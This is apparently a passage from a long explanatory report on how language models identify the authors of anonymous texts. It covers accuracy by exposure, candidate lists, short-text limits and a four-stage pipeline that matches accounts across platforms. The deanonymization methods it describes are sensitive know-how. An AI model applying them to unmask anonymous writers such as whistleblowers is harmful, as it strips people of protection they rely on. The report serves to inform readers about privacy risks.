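The rows for papers and published reviews exclude texts that Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled as AI-generated. Papers are easier to attribute than the other texts because naming any one co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, answers with abbreviated first names or missing middle names counted as correct. Requiring an exact match would have lowered Fable 5.2's score to 50.2%.

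Fable 5.2 was the best model on every kind of text. It named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which came out less than seven weeks earlier. The order of the other models varied with the kind of text. GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse than Opus 5.5 on confidential reviews but slightly better on stories, possibly because the two companies trained their models on different material.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the table whose weights anyone can download, was far behind on nearly everything. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* reports that other open-source models were also ineffective at attribution when the prompt gave them only a label for each author, and that they improved when the researchers added writing samples or descriptions of each author's style. One would expect this if the models knew little about the authors. Both studies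 tested only some open models, so someone limited to open models may still succeed.

The percentages are shares of texts, and prolific Reddit users, who were easier to name, supplied more of the comments. Giving each of the 860 users equal weight lowers Fable 5.2's accuracy from 31% to 24%. The model named 26% of the users at least once. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 79% in one for the programming language C++ to 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more text from programming forums because it helps models write code.

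None of these groups is typical of the public. The reviewers were mostly published researchers, and the Reddit forums were chosen because they were likely to contain long comments. The 55% figure is good evidence about machine-learning reviewers, but it would be a poor estimate for the general public.

### Why exposure matters

Whether a model can name a writer depends largely on how much of that person's writing was probably in its training data. The training data of the best models is secret, so Desai and colleagues estimated this amount indirectly, using several measures. For Reddit, they counted each user's posts and comments in the same forum over a year.

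| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Fable 5.2 named a story's author more often when the author's books had more ratings on Goodreads, a site for readers. It named the author for 4% of the stories by people with no Goodreads profile, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 of those by authors with more than 10,000.

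The same pattern appears among the six people who contributed their confidential reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the two most senior from 66% of their reviews and the other four from 23% of theirs, not counting summary reports, which are shorter.

A model's rating of how familiar a name was predicted whether it would identify the writer, and did so better than the other measures the researchers could compare directly. They gave the model a name or username without any text, asked for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but was right for 76% of reviews by those it had rated 3. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is paired at random with one it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time. Posting activity ranks the pair correctly about 78% of the time.

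The researchers counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of the person's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly. Measures of academic success had much weaker correlations, at 0.13 for the number of papers the reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations.

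One model's familiarity ratings also help predict which writers another model can name. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 35% of published reviews by people to whom Gemini 4 Argon gave an average rating of at least 1.5, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Both companies' models seem to have learned about many of the same people.

A user with a low rating can still be identified. Gemini 4 Argon was right about only 6% of the Reddit comments by users with ratings below 1.5, but there were so many of these comments that they accounted for 70 of its 126 correct answers. If a chatbot gives a low rating when asked "do you know this username?", identification is less likely, at least by that model.

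These are all correlations, and exposure may not explain the whole pattern. People who post constantly may write more distinctively, or belong to small forums where naming a well-known regular is a good guess. But posting activity can't be the full explanation, because among users who were about equally active, Opus 5.5 still identified more of the familiar accounts (17% to 56%, depending on how active they were) than of the others (at most 14%). A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with a person's writing and one without, but that would be very expensive for a model of this size.

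### More reasoning helps with half-remembered writers

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write out before answering. Desai and colleagues varied it on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. Fable 5.2 named about 90% of very familiar accounts whether the effort was low or high. For slightly familiar accounts, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, it rose only from zero to 8%.

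The slightly familiar group contained 19 accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. However, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on slightly familiar accounts, by 21 and 12 percentage points. The researchers compare this to factual questions, where longer reasoning helps models recall obscure facts more than well-known ones. A weak association between a text and a username may produce the name only after the model has written down the text's subject, opinions and habits.

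The main results used the companies' default settings, which were below the maximum for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Someone willing to pay for more computation could therefore do better than the main Reddit figures. In this smaller test, the highest setting raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 70% to 80% across all accounts with which it had any familiarity.

### Recognizing the prose or knowing the field

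A model that names a scientist may be relying on the prose, or may just be linking the subject to someone who works on it. The most obvious clue in the content is a self-citation, and Fable 5.2 named the author correctly far more often when a published review contained one. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews did, and they account for only about a quarter of its correct answers.

Gemini 4 Argon named 76% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 12.5% of those who didn't. AI-generated reviews exaggerate this gap. Leaving out the reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated raises the second figure to 24.6%. Self-citation still makes a large difference, but models can often name a reviewer without it.

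Desai and colleagues ran a test of topic knowledge on 34 papers, and accuracy rose from 12% with keywords to 76% with the full text. The test can't show how much the prose contributes, because style and content overlap and because the prompt included the question of who wrote the paper only when it also included the full text.

A similar experiment on peer reviews gives a cleaner measure of topic knowledge, because the reviewer didn't write the abstract of the paper under review. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the title and abstract of each paper and asked who had reviewed it. It was right for 2.0% of 789 reviews, compared with 28.4% when it could read the review. Most of its correct answers therefore depended on something in the review. This might have been the prose, or it might have been content such as the reviewer's technical objections, favourite references or remarks about their own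 background.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, put more weight on content. They gave models the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The 20 graduate researchers who tried the same task managed 11%, which is worse than guessing, so they are a poor benchmark for the model.

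Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's success to recurring choices of problem and method, and argue that their test excludes style. The second claim is too strong, because an abstract is still a sample of someone's prose. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlists averaged 1.8 names and included the true author 84% of the time. When they were the most closely matched specialists, the shortlists grew to 2.8 names but included the author only 51% of the time. Random shortlists of that length would include the author slightly more often, so this model apparently relied mostly on the general topic.

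The much stronger results of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on full reviews show that models can use much more than the general topic, but no experiment has yet measured how much of the difference comes from style. Rewriting a text with AI changes its style and is supposed to keep its content. This lowers accuracy, but models still identify some authors, so style and content probably both matter.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

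Suppose a manager shows Dana a printout in which a model names her and gives five reasons. Even if all the reasons are true, they may not be what led the model to name her.

Desai and colleagues did check whether the reasons were true. Gemini 4 Argon took 20,000 explanations that four models (not including Fable 5.2) had written about ICML reviews and extracted statements checkable against outside sources, such as claims about what a researcher had published. Most explanations contained no such statement, and the average was 0.42 per explanation. Argon then used Google Search to check 5,477 statements and could assess 5,414. It judged that the evidence supported 95.9% of those, contradicted 161, and was insufficient for 61. Argon had written many of the explanations, so it was partly checking its own work.

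Even if the 95.9% figure is exactly right, it shows only that models rarely invent facts in these explanations. If a model names Dana and says that she works nights, the statement about her shift can be true even if the model chose her name because of the double spaces, or if Marcus wrote the complaint. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is an example of the second case. It supplied over a quarter of the statements that Argon extracted but named the right reviewer only 5.4% of the time. Since Argon contradicted so few statements overall, most of DeepSeek's were probably true, and most of them must have accompanied wrong names.

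Explanations can still help someone judge whether an answer is reliable. Fable 5.2 was right about the ICML reviewer more often when it mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier research, and less often when it mentioned the layout or standard format of a peer review (a correlation of −0.36). But this could happen even if the explanations had no connection with how the model chose the name, because a review full of specific arguments gives the model more to recognize and more to write about afterwards.

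Of the models in the study, only DeepSeek made its full reasoning available. The researchers found mostly hedging and indecision in it, so it doesn't settle how the model names a writer either.

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's answer by changing the feature and asking again. Desai and colleagues did this with dates in a related task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text. They changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. Opus 5.5 then switched its verdict on who had written the prose for four documents, the same number as when the researchers repeated the question with the original text. If it had named a date as the decisive reason, that explanation would probably have been wrong. When DeepSeek judged whether the ideas came from a person or an AI, it switched 29 documents to "AI" after the dates changed, compared with eight on a simple repeat, so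 dates did influence its answers.

Hicke and Mimno applied the same approach to authorship, noting that earlier research had relied on asking language models which features they use. They altered sentences from the novels they had held back, then measured how much worse their trained models became at naming the author. Removing punctuation or capital letters lowered accuracy slightly, and hiding proper nouns lowered Llama's accuracy by about nine percentage points. Shuffling the words or hiding the function words lowered accuracy the most. Flan-T5 XL did worse on shuffled sentences than a simple program that ignores word order.

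When they hid the same number of words at random, instead of only function words, Llama's accuracy was another eight points lower. Mosteller and Wallace built their method on function words because these vary so little with subject, but a language model seems to rely at least as much on other words. Shuffled sentences are unlike anything the models had trained on, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from that unfamiliarity. Small models trained on 27 novelists may also use different clues from those Fable 5.2 uses.

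Someone could test Dana's printout in the same way. If the model cites her British spelling, they could change the complaint to American spelling and ask the model again several times, since answers vary from run to run. If her name keeps appearing, the model can produce it without the British spelling.

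## How language models match a text against candidates and the web

An investigator often has more than the unsigned text. Dana's employer has her old emails and a staff list, and anyone can search the web. A language model can use all of these, which puts people at risk of being identified even if they have published too little for a model to identify them from its training data alone.

### Comparing known and unsigned writing

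The simplest method is to paste the complaint and some of Dana's emails into one prompt and ask whether the same person wrote both. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo and older models on blog posts and emails from the energy company Enron. They also gave the models writing samples from 10 or 20 candidates and asked which candidate wrote another text.

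Researchers compared four prompts. The simplest contained only the question, while the most detailed included instructions to ignore topic and examine ten features, including modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings. With ten bloggers to choose from, GPT-4 Turbo identified the correct author 37% of the time with the simplest prompt and 87% with the most detailed one. On the emails, the detailed prompt raised its accuracy from 73% to 90%. But each score comes from only 30 texts, so 87% means 26 correct answers.

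With 20 candidates, the best scores fell to 62.5% for blogs and 80% for emails. More candidates means more people who happen to write like the author. In a later survey, Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to limits on how much text a model can process at once, but that is unlikely to be the main reason here, because 20 short blog posts take up a tiny part of what GPT-4 Turbo can read.

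One published example shows that the models' explanations were unreliable. GPT-4 compared two film reviews by the same person, one of a teen comedy and one of a Stephen King adaptation. With the bare prompt, it said the authors were different and mixed up which review was which. With the detailed prompt, it answered correctly but cited "occasional ellipses" that appear in neither review.

Later studies mostly failed to reproduce the benefit of the detailed prompt. *Sui Generis* (2024) tested models on Latin texts by 22 authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were about as accurate as GPT-4 had been in English, but telling the models to consider philological and historical features generally made the results worse. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 480 pairs of German social media texts. The model did better with a plain question than with Huang's list of features in either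 English or German. A newer model may examine such features without being told to, in which case the list would only restrict it.

*GerAV* is also a much larger test of same-author judgements, with over 400,000 pairs of texts from Reddit and Twitter. Kiefer and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, on pairs labelled "same author" or "different authors". On the 480 pairs, the trained model beat GPT-5 by 3 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.08 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Its average F1 across the full test sets was 0.83, against 0.74 for the best style embedding and 0.66 for the best small model without special training. In half of the pairs, both texts had the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would have had an F1 of 0.67. An employer could run the trained model on its own computers, without sending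 staff emails to an AI company.

Pairs on different topics were harder, lowering the average F1 across all the systems by 0.06. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) made topic misleading by pairing *Guardian* articles by one journalist on different subjects, and articles by different journalists on the same subject. GPT-4 Turbo recognized 51% of the same-author pairs and wrongly accepted about 18% of the different-author pairs, so it was right about two-thirds of the time. Baichuan2 accepted nearly every pair. These models are now old, but the test shows why a high score on ordinary pairs doesn't prove that a model can recognize style.

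### Adding a list of names

A list of names contains far less information than a folder of writing samples, but it can still help if the model has already learned about many of the people on it. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the public list of ICML reviewers, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy using the list was 84%, so the model named about nine in ten of the reviewers it could have found there.

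The list may have helped by ruling out well-known researchers who had not reviewed for the conference. It may also have supplied names that the model associated with the writing too weakly to produce without the list. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

The list also guaranteed some errors, because about 320 of the 2,000 reviews were by people who were not on it. The model failed on only about 160 reviews by people who were on the list.

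In double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, but a reviewer may have a few guesses about who wrote a paper. To study this situation, Gloire and Mitra gave a model each paper's title and abstract with five possible authors, and counted the paper's last author as the right answer. They had first asked for names without a list, but their two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, gave answers too inconsistent to analyse.

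How much the list helped depended on who else was on it:

| The four wrong candidates | Model | Right author ranked first |
|---|---|---:|
| Researchers from unrelated fields | Qwen2.5-72B | 68.5% |
| Specialists on similar topics | Qwen2.5-72B | 42.3% |
| Specialists on similar topics | Llama 3-70B | 40.4% |
| More closely matched specialists | Llama 3-70B | 37.0% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the models could partly distinguish people even within the same field.

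One published result seems to contradict this, but it probably contains a misprint. Shortlists for the most closely matched specialists are reported to average 2.78 names yet include the right author only 51% of the time. The researchers made each shortlist by adding names, starting with the one the model rated most likely, until the model's total confidence in them reached a set level. A shortlist can't get shorter as the required confidence rises, but their table lists 1.78 names at 50% confidence, 2.78 at 60% and 2.00 at 70%. Random shortlists of 1.78 names would include the author about 36% of the time, so 51% is clearly better than chance.

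The researchers also repeated the test counting only each paper's most published author as correct, and then only its least published author. The shortlists averaged about two names and included the most published author 54% of the time and the least published author 52% of the time. This suggests that giving a model a list of candidates may expose junior researchers almost as much as senior ones, whereas naming from memory works best on people who are well represented in its training data. But the least published author isn't necessarily unknown, and nobody has run this comparison on the newest models.

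### Linking anonymous texts to each other

An investigator may have only unsigned texts, with no names or signed samples to compare them to. Wen and colleagues designed *AIDBench* with peer review in mind. A conference may give a reviewer a new random label for each paper so that nobody can connect the reviews. Someone who did connect them would have more text to analyse and would know more about the reviewer's interests.

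The benchmark's main new collection is 24,095 machine-learning papers by 1,500 authors, and the rest is emails, blog posts, film reviews and newspaper articles. It contains no peer reviews. In one test, the researchers mixed the abstracts of 50 papers by five authors, removed the names, and asked a model which abstracts were most likely to share an author with a chosen one. GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing. This fell to 53% when the researchers told it to ignore topic and focus on style. With two authors instead of five, the two prompts worked about equally well.

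These averages come from only ten groups of authors, and results varied widely between groups, so the 17-point difference might not appear with more groups. The difference does make sense, though, because researchers tend to return to the same problems, and a model that ignores topic discards that evidence.

Wen and colleagues also tried a pool of 200 papers, which was too much text for some models to process at once. They used an embedding program to pick the 50 papers closest in meaning to the target, then had a language model rank those. The embedding program's first choice was right 10% of the time. Ranking by GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 40%, and ranking by Kimi, a Chinese model, raised it to 50%, but ranking by GPT-3.5 lowered it to 2%. A quick embedding search followed by ranking can therefore work well if the language model is good enough. More recent work, including *ECHO* (2026),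 studies peer reviews and their links to submitted papers.

### Matching people across platforms

Lermen and colleagues used the same combination of search and reading on tens of thousands of people. Their largest experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 users of Hacker News. As in their smaller Hacker News test, the researchers chose people who had publicly linked the two accounts, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. They then ran four stages:

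1. **Extract.** A language model reads each Hacker News user's posts and summarizes them as a biographical profile, which might mention a job, a city and some interests. It also summarizes the jobs and schools on each LinkedIn profile.
2. **Search.** An embedding program turns every summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each LinkedIn profile, it finds the 100 most similar Hacker News profiles.
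3. **Reason.** A cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads the 100 profiles and picks the likeliest match or none. A more capable model, GPT-5.2, then checks that one match.
4. **Calibrate.** GPT-5.2 states its confidence, and the investigator keeps only matches above a chosen cut-off. A higher cut-off produces fewer wrong names but finds fewer people.

The table shows the share of the 987 people each method found when the researchers set the cut-off so that 90% or 99% of its matches were right.

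| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the best version found about 445 people and made four or five wrong matches. The search stage alone rarely reached that precision, because the profile most similar to a person's often belongs to someone else. Extra reasoning made little difference at 90% precision, but it helped GPT-5.2 distinguish near-certain matches from likely ones.

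The classical method adapts one that Narayanan and Shmatikov devised to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings. In this experiment it compared 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, and gave rare ones more weight. The table shows that language models can extract and weigh personal details from ordinary prose much better than a method that uses a fixed checklist. The classical method is not a form of stylometry, so the table doesn't show whether language models beat stylometric methods such as Delta or LambdaG.

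The method's success fell only gradually as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% among a million, though no one has tested a pool that large. Every person in these tests had a matching account in the pool, which raises precision.

Two experiments on Reddit show that users are easier to match when they disclose more. In one, the researchers split the posts of 9,781 film fans between the main film forum and five smaller ones, and reduced each set to a list of films, ratings and comments about them. The method matched 8.5% of users at 90% precision. It matched 48% of those who mentioned at least ten of the same films in both sets, compared with 3% of those with one film in common.

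The other experiment simulated a person abandoning one account and opening another. The researchers split each user's comments into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them, and searched for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates. Gemini 3 Pro then chose among the 15 closest profiles from the search. The researchers ranked the resulting matches by how likely they were to be correct, using GPT-5-mini to compare them two at a time. At 99% precision, the method identified about a third of the users.

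An agent with web access doesn't need a prepared list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues' agent, which identified two-thirds of the Hacker News users in a separate test, cost between $1 and $4 per profile. They also tried it on people who were actually anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, and 33 of them had described their past research. The agent named 11 of those 33. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be right, but couldn't be certain.

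The experiments with known answers probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links their Hacker News account to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying hard to hide, and may post more about their work than someone trying to stay anonymous. Two halves of one Reddit account are also more alike than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps separate.

### What each method loses when someone rewrites the text

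These methods rely on style and content to different degrees, so rewriting should affect them differently. The last column of this table applies to a rewrite that changes the wording throughout but keeps every fact.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Main evidence | Likely loss from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with known writing, ignoring topic | Samples from each suspect | Style | Most of the evidence |
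| Ordinary comparison with known writing | Samples from each suspect | Style and content | The style evidence |
| Naming from memory, with or without a list | A writer the model knows | Style and content | The style evidence, though a short list leaves fewer people to rule out |
| Matching a title and abstract to a list | A few plausible names | Research topic and approach | Little |
| Matching across platforms | Other profiles or web access | Personal facts | Little |

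The table is mostly inferred from how the methods work, since none of these studies tested all of them on the same rewritten texts. The inference is fairly strong for matching across platforms, because the extraction stage replaces people's posts with a model's summary, which discards most of their phrasing and punctuation, and the method still finds many of those people. Some style may survive, since Lermen and colleagues include writing style among the features that a summary can record. But a user who paraphrased every post beforehand would mostly remove evidence that the method doesn't use.

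Removing facts, especially unusual combinations of them, would do more to defeat the matching. In the film experiment, one shared title rarely identified anyone, but ten often did. A series of posts that each seem harmless can therefore identify a person.

Which facts are revealing also depends on who is looking. The broken loading door could help a stranger work out which warehouse the complaint is about, but it hardly helps Dana's employer identify her, because all ten people on the night shift know about it. To tell them apart, the employer needs their writing habits or a detail that only one of them would mention. If Dana leaves out any such detail and has a chatbot rewrite the rest, she may be fairly well hidden from her employer, even though a stranger could still tell where she works.

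## Short texts

The warehouse complaint is only 150 words long, which gives a linguist who counts words very little evidence. Yet in 2026 several writers reported that a language model had named them from even shorter texts. Both can be true, because the linguist and the model rely on different evidence.

### Chance variation in word counts

Suppose that a certain word makes up 2% of everything Dana writes. The rate in any one sample of n words will usually differ a little from her true rate, p. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

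standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| Length of sample | Expected uses of the word | Typical variation in the count | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 words | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 5,000 words | 100 | 9.9 | 0.2 percentage points |

In a 100-word sample, Dana's observed rate could easily be 1% or 3%, and about 13% of such samples would not contain the word. The error shrinks with the square root of the length, so fifty times as much text makes it only about seven times smaller.

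If Marcus's true rate is 3%, he would use the word about 150 times in 5,000 words, compared with Dana's 100. That gap is about three times as large as chance usually produces. In 100 words, he would use it about three times and she would use it about twice, but in roughly 40% of such pairs of samples Dana would use it at least as often as Marcus.

An analyst can combine evidence from many words, as Mosteller and Wallace did with thirty, but most words make up much less than 2% of a text. Hamilton favoured "upon", yet at three uses per thousand words it would appear in only about a quarter of 100-word samples of his writing. Because writers tend to repeat a word within a short stretch of text, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

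### How much text the older methods need

In 2015, the stylometrist Maciej Eder tested how sample length affects attribution by drawing samples of different sizes from texts whose authors were known. According to Wang's survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023, updated 2026), Eder found that reliable attribution took about 5,000 words for novels in English, German, Polish and Hungarian, and about 2,500 for Latin prose. He called results below 3,000 words "disastrous", and at 1,000 words more than 60% of the attributions were false.

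Scholars often have to work with short texts. *Stylometry for Noisy Medieval Data* (2020) analysed a manuscript in which half the texts had fewer than about 3,500 words and the shortest had 298. The researchers dropped texts under 1,000 words. They acknowledged that this limit was low by Eder's standards, but a higher one would have excluded too many texts.

Forensic linguists usually have less text to work with, because a threat or a text message may be only a few dozen words long. In a 2019 study by Halvani and colleagues that Wang summarizes, cutting texts to 250 characters, or 40 to 50 words, lowered one verification method's c@1 score from 0.97 to 0.73 and another's from 0.92 to 0.51, about the same as random guessing. On the German social media texts in *GerAV*, F1 rose from about 0.78 with 25 words to nearly 1 with 900. The 25-word score is not far above the 0.67 for always answering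 "same author".

The test data most similar to the warehouse complaint is probably the set of hotel and restaurant reviews on which Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG. Given its error rates on those reviews, a match multiplies the odds that a candidate wrote the text by about three. If LambdaG did equally well on the complaint, a match with Dana would raise the probability that she wrote it from 10% (one of ten night-shift workers) to about 26%, which might justify asking her a question but couldn't justify dismissing her.

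Some results on tweets look much better than Eder's figures suggest. Wang describes a neural network that read tweets character by character and chose among 50 authors, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. The network was right 54% of the time with 50 known tweets per author and 76% with 1,000. With 1,000 authors and 200 known tweets each, accuracy was 36.5%.

Those experiments varied the amount of known writing, but the disputed text was always a single tweet. More known writing gives a better estimate of each candidate's habits, but it doesn't reduce chance variation in the disputed text. The network probably did well because tweets contain odd spellings, emoticons and favourite topics. A publisher would have removed most of these from a novel, or a count of common words would miss them. Tweets also vary much less in sentence length than other web writing, so a tweet isn't just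 a long text cut short. No single minimum length applies to every method and every kind of writing.

### Writers who tested a model on themselves

The best-known report about language models is *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), by the journalist Kelsey Piper. She gave models 125 words from an unpublished column about *Servant of the People*, a Ukrainian television comedy, and asked who wrote the passage. Claude Opus 4.7 named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both of whom write about similar subjects.

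Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her, and ChatGPT attributed the novel to the novelist K. J. Parker. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Claude succeeded each time on 150-word snippets, but didn't mention that it needed a longer excerpt for fiction.

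In a *Washington Post* column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), Megan McArdle gave Opus 4.7 smaller and smaller passages of her unpublished writing to find out how little it needed to identify her. It needed 1,441 words from the first chapter of a romance novel and 1,132 from the first chapter of a science fiction novel. For a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed the most specific biographical details, 124 words were enough, depending on the passage.

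Piper used unpublished texts, which rules out memorization. To guard against other leaks of her identity, she used a private mode with the memory feature off, got the same answer through the programming interface, and had a friend repeat the test on his own computer. These precautions matter because account information and saved preferences can affect the model's answer. In an early run of their own study, Desai and colleagues saw Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, quote the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. One of Piper's readers kept getting the wrong names until he deleted a list of writers from his saved preferences that included most of those names. After that, the model named Piper every time.

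Another reader objected that the model might favour Piper because she is known for this guessing game. To find out, someone would have to give the model many similar texts by other people and count how often it answered "Piper". Piper tried a few messages by friends, and at least once the model named her instead of the friend.

Tom Chivers of Semafor repeated the experiment successfully with part of his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the passage was already published. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, did a better replication in *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026). He used three short unpublished paragraphs about a family gathering, one only 55 words long. Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini all identified him from each paragraph. None identified him from any of four college application drafts from 2003, though these were longer, at 332 to 602 words.

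Other attempts failed. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, the blogger Mills describes giving Claude the full text of a recent post, accidentally including the blog's title. Claude still couldn't name the author. A commenter there with hundreds of pages of published technical writing said that Opus 4.7 was hopeless at identifying his travel writing, even when told his academic field.

Results also depend on the model version and on how people access it. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Opus 4.7 had often identified its writer, who has a small online presence. Opus 4.8, the next version, refused much more often and never named the writer correctly when it guessed. One commenter reported that Opus 4.8 failed on one of their texts but succeeded on another of 500 words. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude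 Code, but for only 14 through the API. A failed attempt in one app is therefore poor evidence that a text's author can't be identified.

These trials show that a model can sometimes name a writer from 50 to 150 words of new text. They can't show how often, because the people who tried it were mostly prolific writers. Columnists also have less reason to write about a trial in which the model fails to recognize them. Looking for the shortest passage that works makes the model look better than it is. McArdle's 124 words were the best result among several passages, and another 124 words of the same eulogy might have failed. Trials with a handful of famous writers can't establish that writing style is nearly as unique as a fingerprint, though FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) cites them in support of that idea.

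### Accuracy by length in a larger test

Desai and colleagues chose their texts before testing and counted failures as well as successes. Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 4 of 29 stories with fewer than 500 words (13.8%) and 13 of 30 stories with more than 4,000 (43.3%). These samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 31% for the shorter stories and 27% to 61% for the longer ones.

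Length may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers compared different stories rather than the same stories cut to different lengths. If writers of long stories and novel excerpts tend to be better known than writers of very short fiction, some of the gap comes from fame.

The confidential reviews from six researchers have a similar problem. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the 266 ordinary reviews but only 31% of the 132 meta-reviews, which are short reports that sum up the other reviewers' opinions. For Opus 5.5, the rates were 51% and 21%. But two people wrote all the meta-reviews. Someone summarizing other people's objections also has less opportunity to make characteristic ones of their own, so a meta-review would probably be harder to attribute than an ordinary review of the same length.

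The shortest story in the study had 181 words, and the researchers kept only Reddit comments of at least 200 words, so neither collection shows how often a model can identify the author of something as short as the warehouse complaint. Tests on much shorter passages, by Hicke and Mimno and by Berman and colleagues, used published sentences and quotations that the models may have memorized. Nobody seems to have taken new texts by ordinary writers, cut each one to 50, 100 and 200 words, and measured how often a current model still identifies the author.

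### Why a few words can be enough

Identifying an author by word frequencies requires enough text for words to repeat, but a revealing detail can help even if it appears only once. Suppose a model knows 100,000 writers well enough to name them. A detail that fits one writer in fifty leaves 2,000 candidates, a second equally rare detail leaves 40, and a third leaves about one. Three such details fit easily into a 55-word paragraph. One of Kaufman's paragraphs was an email about which way the fans should blow at a dance, and few people who write a lot online also think about how to cool dancers without making the musicians too cold.

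In practice, details overlap, and most people who share the first may also share the second, in which case the second narrows the field very little. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* ("truesight" is a nickname for recognizing people from their writing), Järviniemi gave the model two of his private messages, about 45 words in all, which mentioned a list of Finns and the testing of language models. These details narrowed the field to a couple of people, but the model chose the wrong one more often. In 30 runs, it named Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on the same forum, 17 times and Järviniemi 12 times, and once it gave Järviniemi's surname with the wrong first name.

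The model was better at telling authors apart when the texts were longer. It consistently named Järviniemi from a 500-word piece about a card game he had studied, and still did so in six runs out of six after he removed the paragraph about the game. In another 500-word text, he cut sentences from the end until the model stopped recognizing him. When he removed one sentence, in which he worried that other people would dismiss something as not objective, correct answers fell from six in 12 runs to none. He thinks the model was responding to his style, but the sentence also expresses a personal attitude, so the model may have been responding to content. The size of the effect is uncertain because he chose the sentence after seeing the drop.

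The model's answer also depends on the odds it assigns to each author before reading the text, much as the attribution of the Federalist Papers depended on the historians' initial odds. Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 the sentence "This topic came up in a discussion with my mother last week" and insisted on a guess. When it guessed, it most often named Scott Alexander. Nothing in the sentence points to him, so he seems to be roughly the model's default guess, at least when a prompt mentions an experiment on language models.

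Mills argues that a model named Piper largely because models attribute text to the most famous writer in its niche, and she is that writer in hers. If so, very short texts make models seem better at recognizing famous writers than they are. A model that answers "Piper" for all prose from her circle will be right about everything she wrote, even if it can't distinguish her from anyone else in it. But the theory doesn't explain every result. Järviniemi believes the model learned less about him than about Sotala, yet it still identified him from longer texts. Other models also named other famous people when given Piper's short column.

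A model's familiarity with a writer helps only if the new text resembles what the model has learned about them. This may be why Piper and McArdle were harder to recognize in fiction. Neither is known as a novelist, and characters' lives and opinions needn't match the author's. Kaufman suspects that his style has changed since 2003, but his old essays may also have lacked the subjects he is now known for. A rare detail like the complaint's broken loading door could identify a writer in very few words, but only if the model has already connected that door with Dana.

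## Text edited by journalists and publishers

If a local newspaper uses Dana's complaint, an editor or reporter will change her wording first. The kind of change they make determines what evidence of her authorship remains.

### Three degrees of editing

Copy-editing corrects mistakes and applies the publication's house style, meaning its rules on spelling, punctuation and layout. Substantive rewriting changes the sentences themselves and often their order. A reporter may instead write a new article, quote a few of the complainant's words and discard the rest. Here is one invented sentence at each stage:

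| Version | Text |
|---|---|
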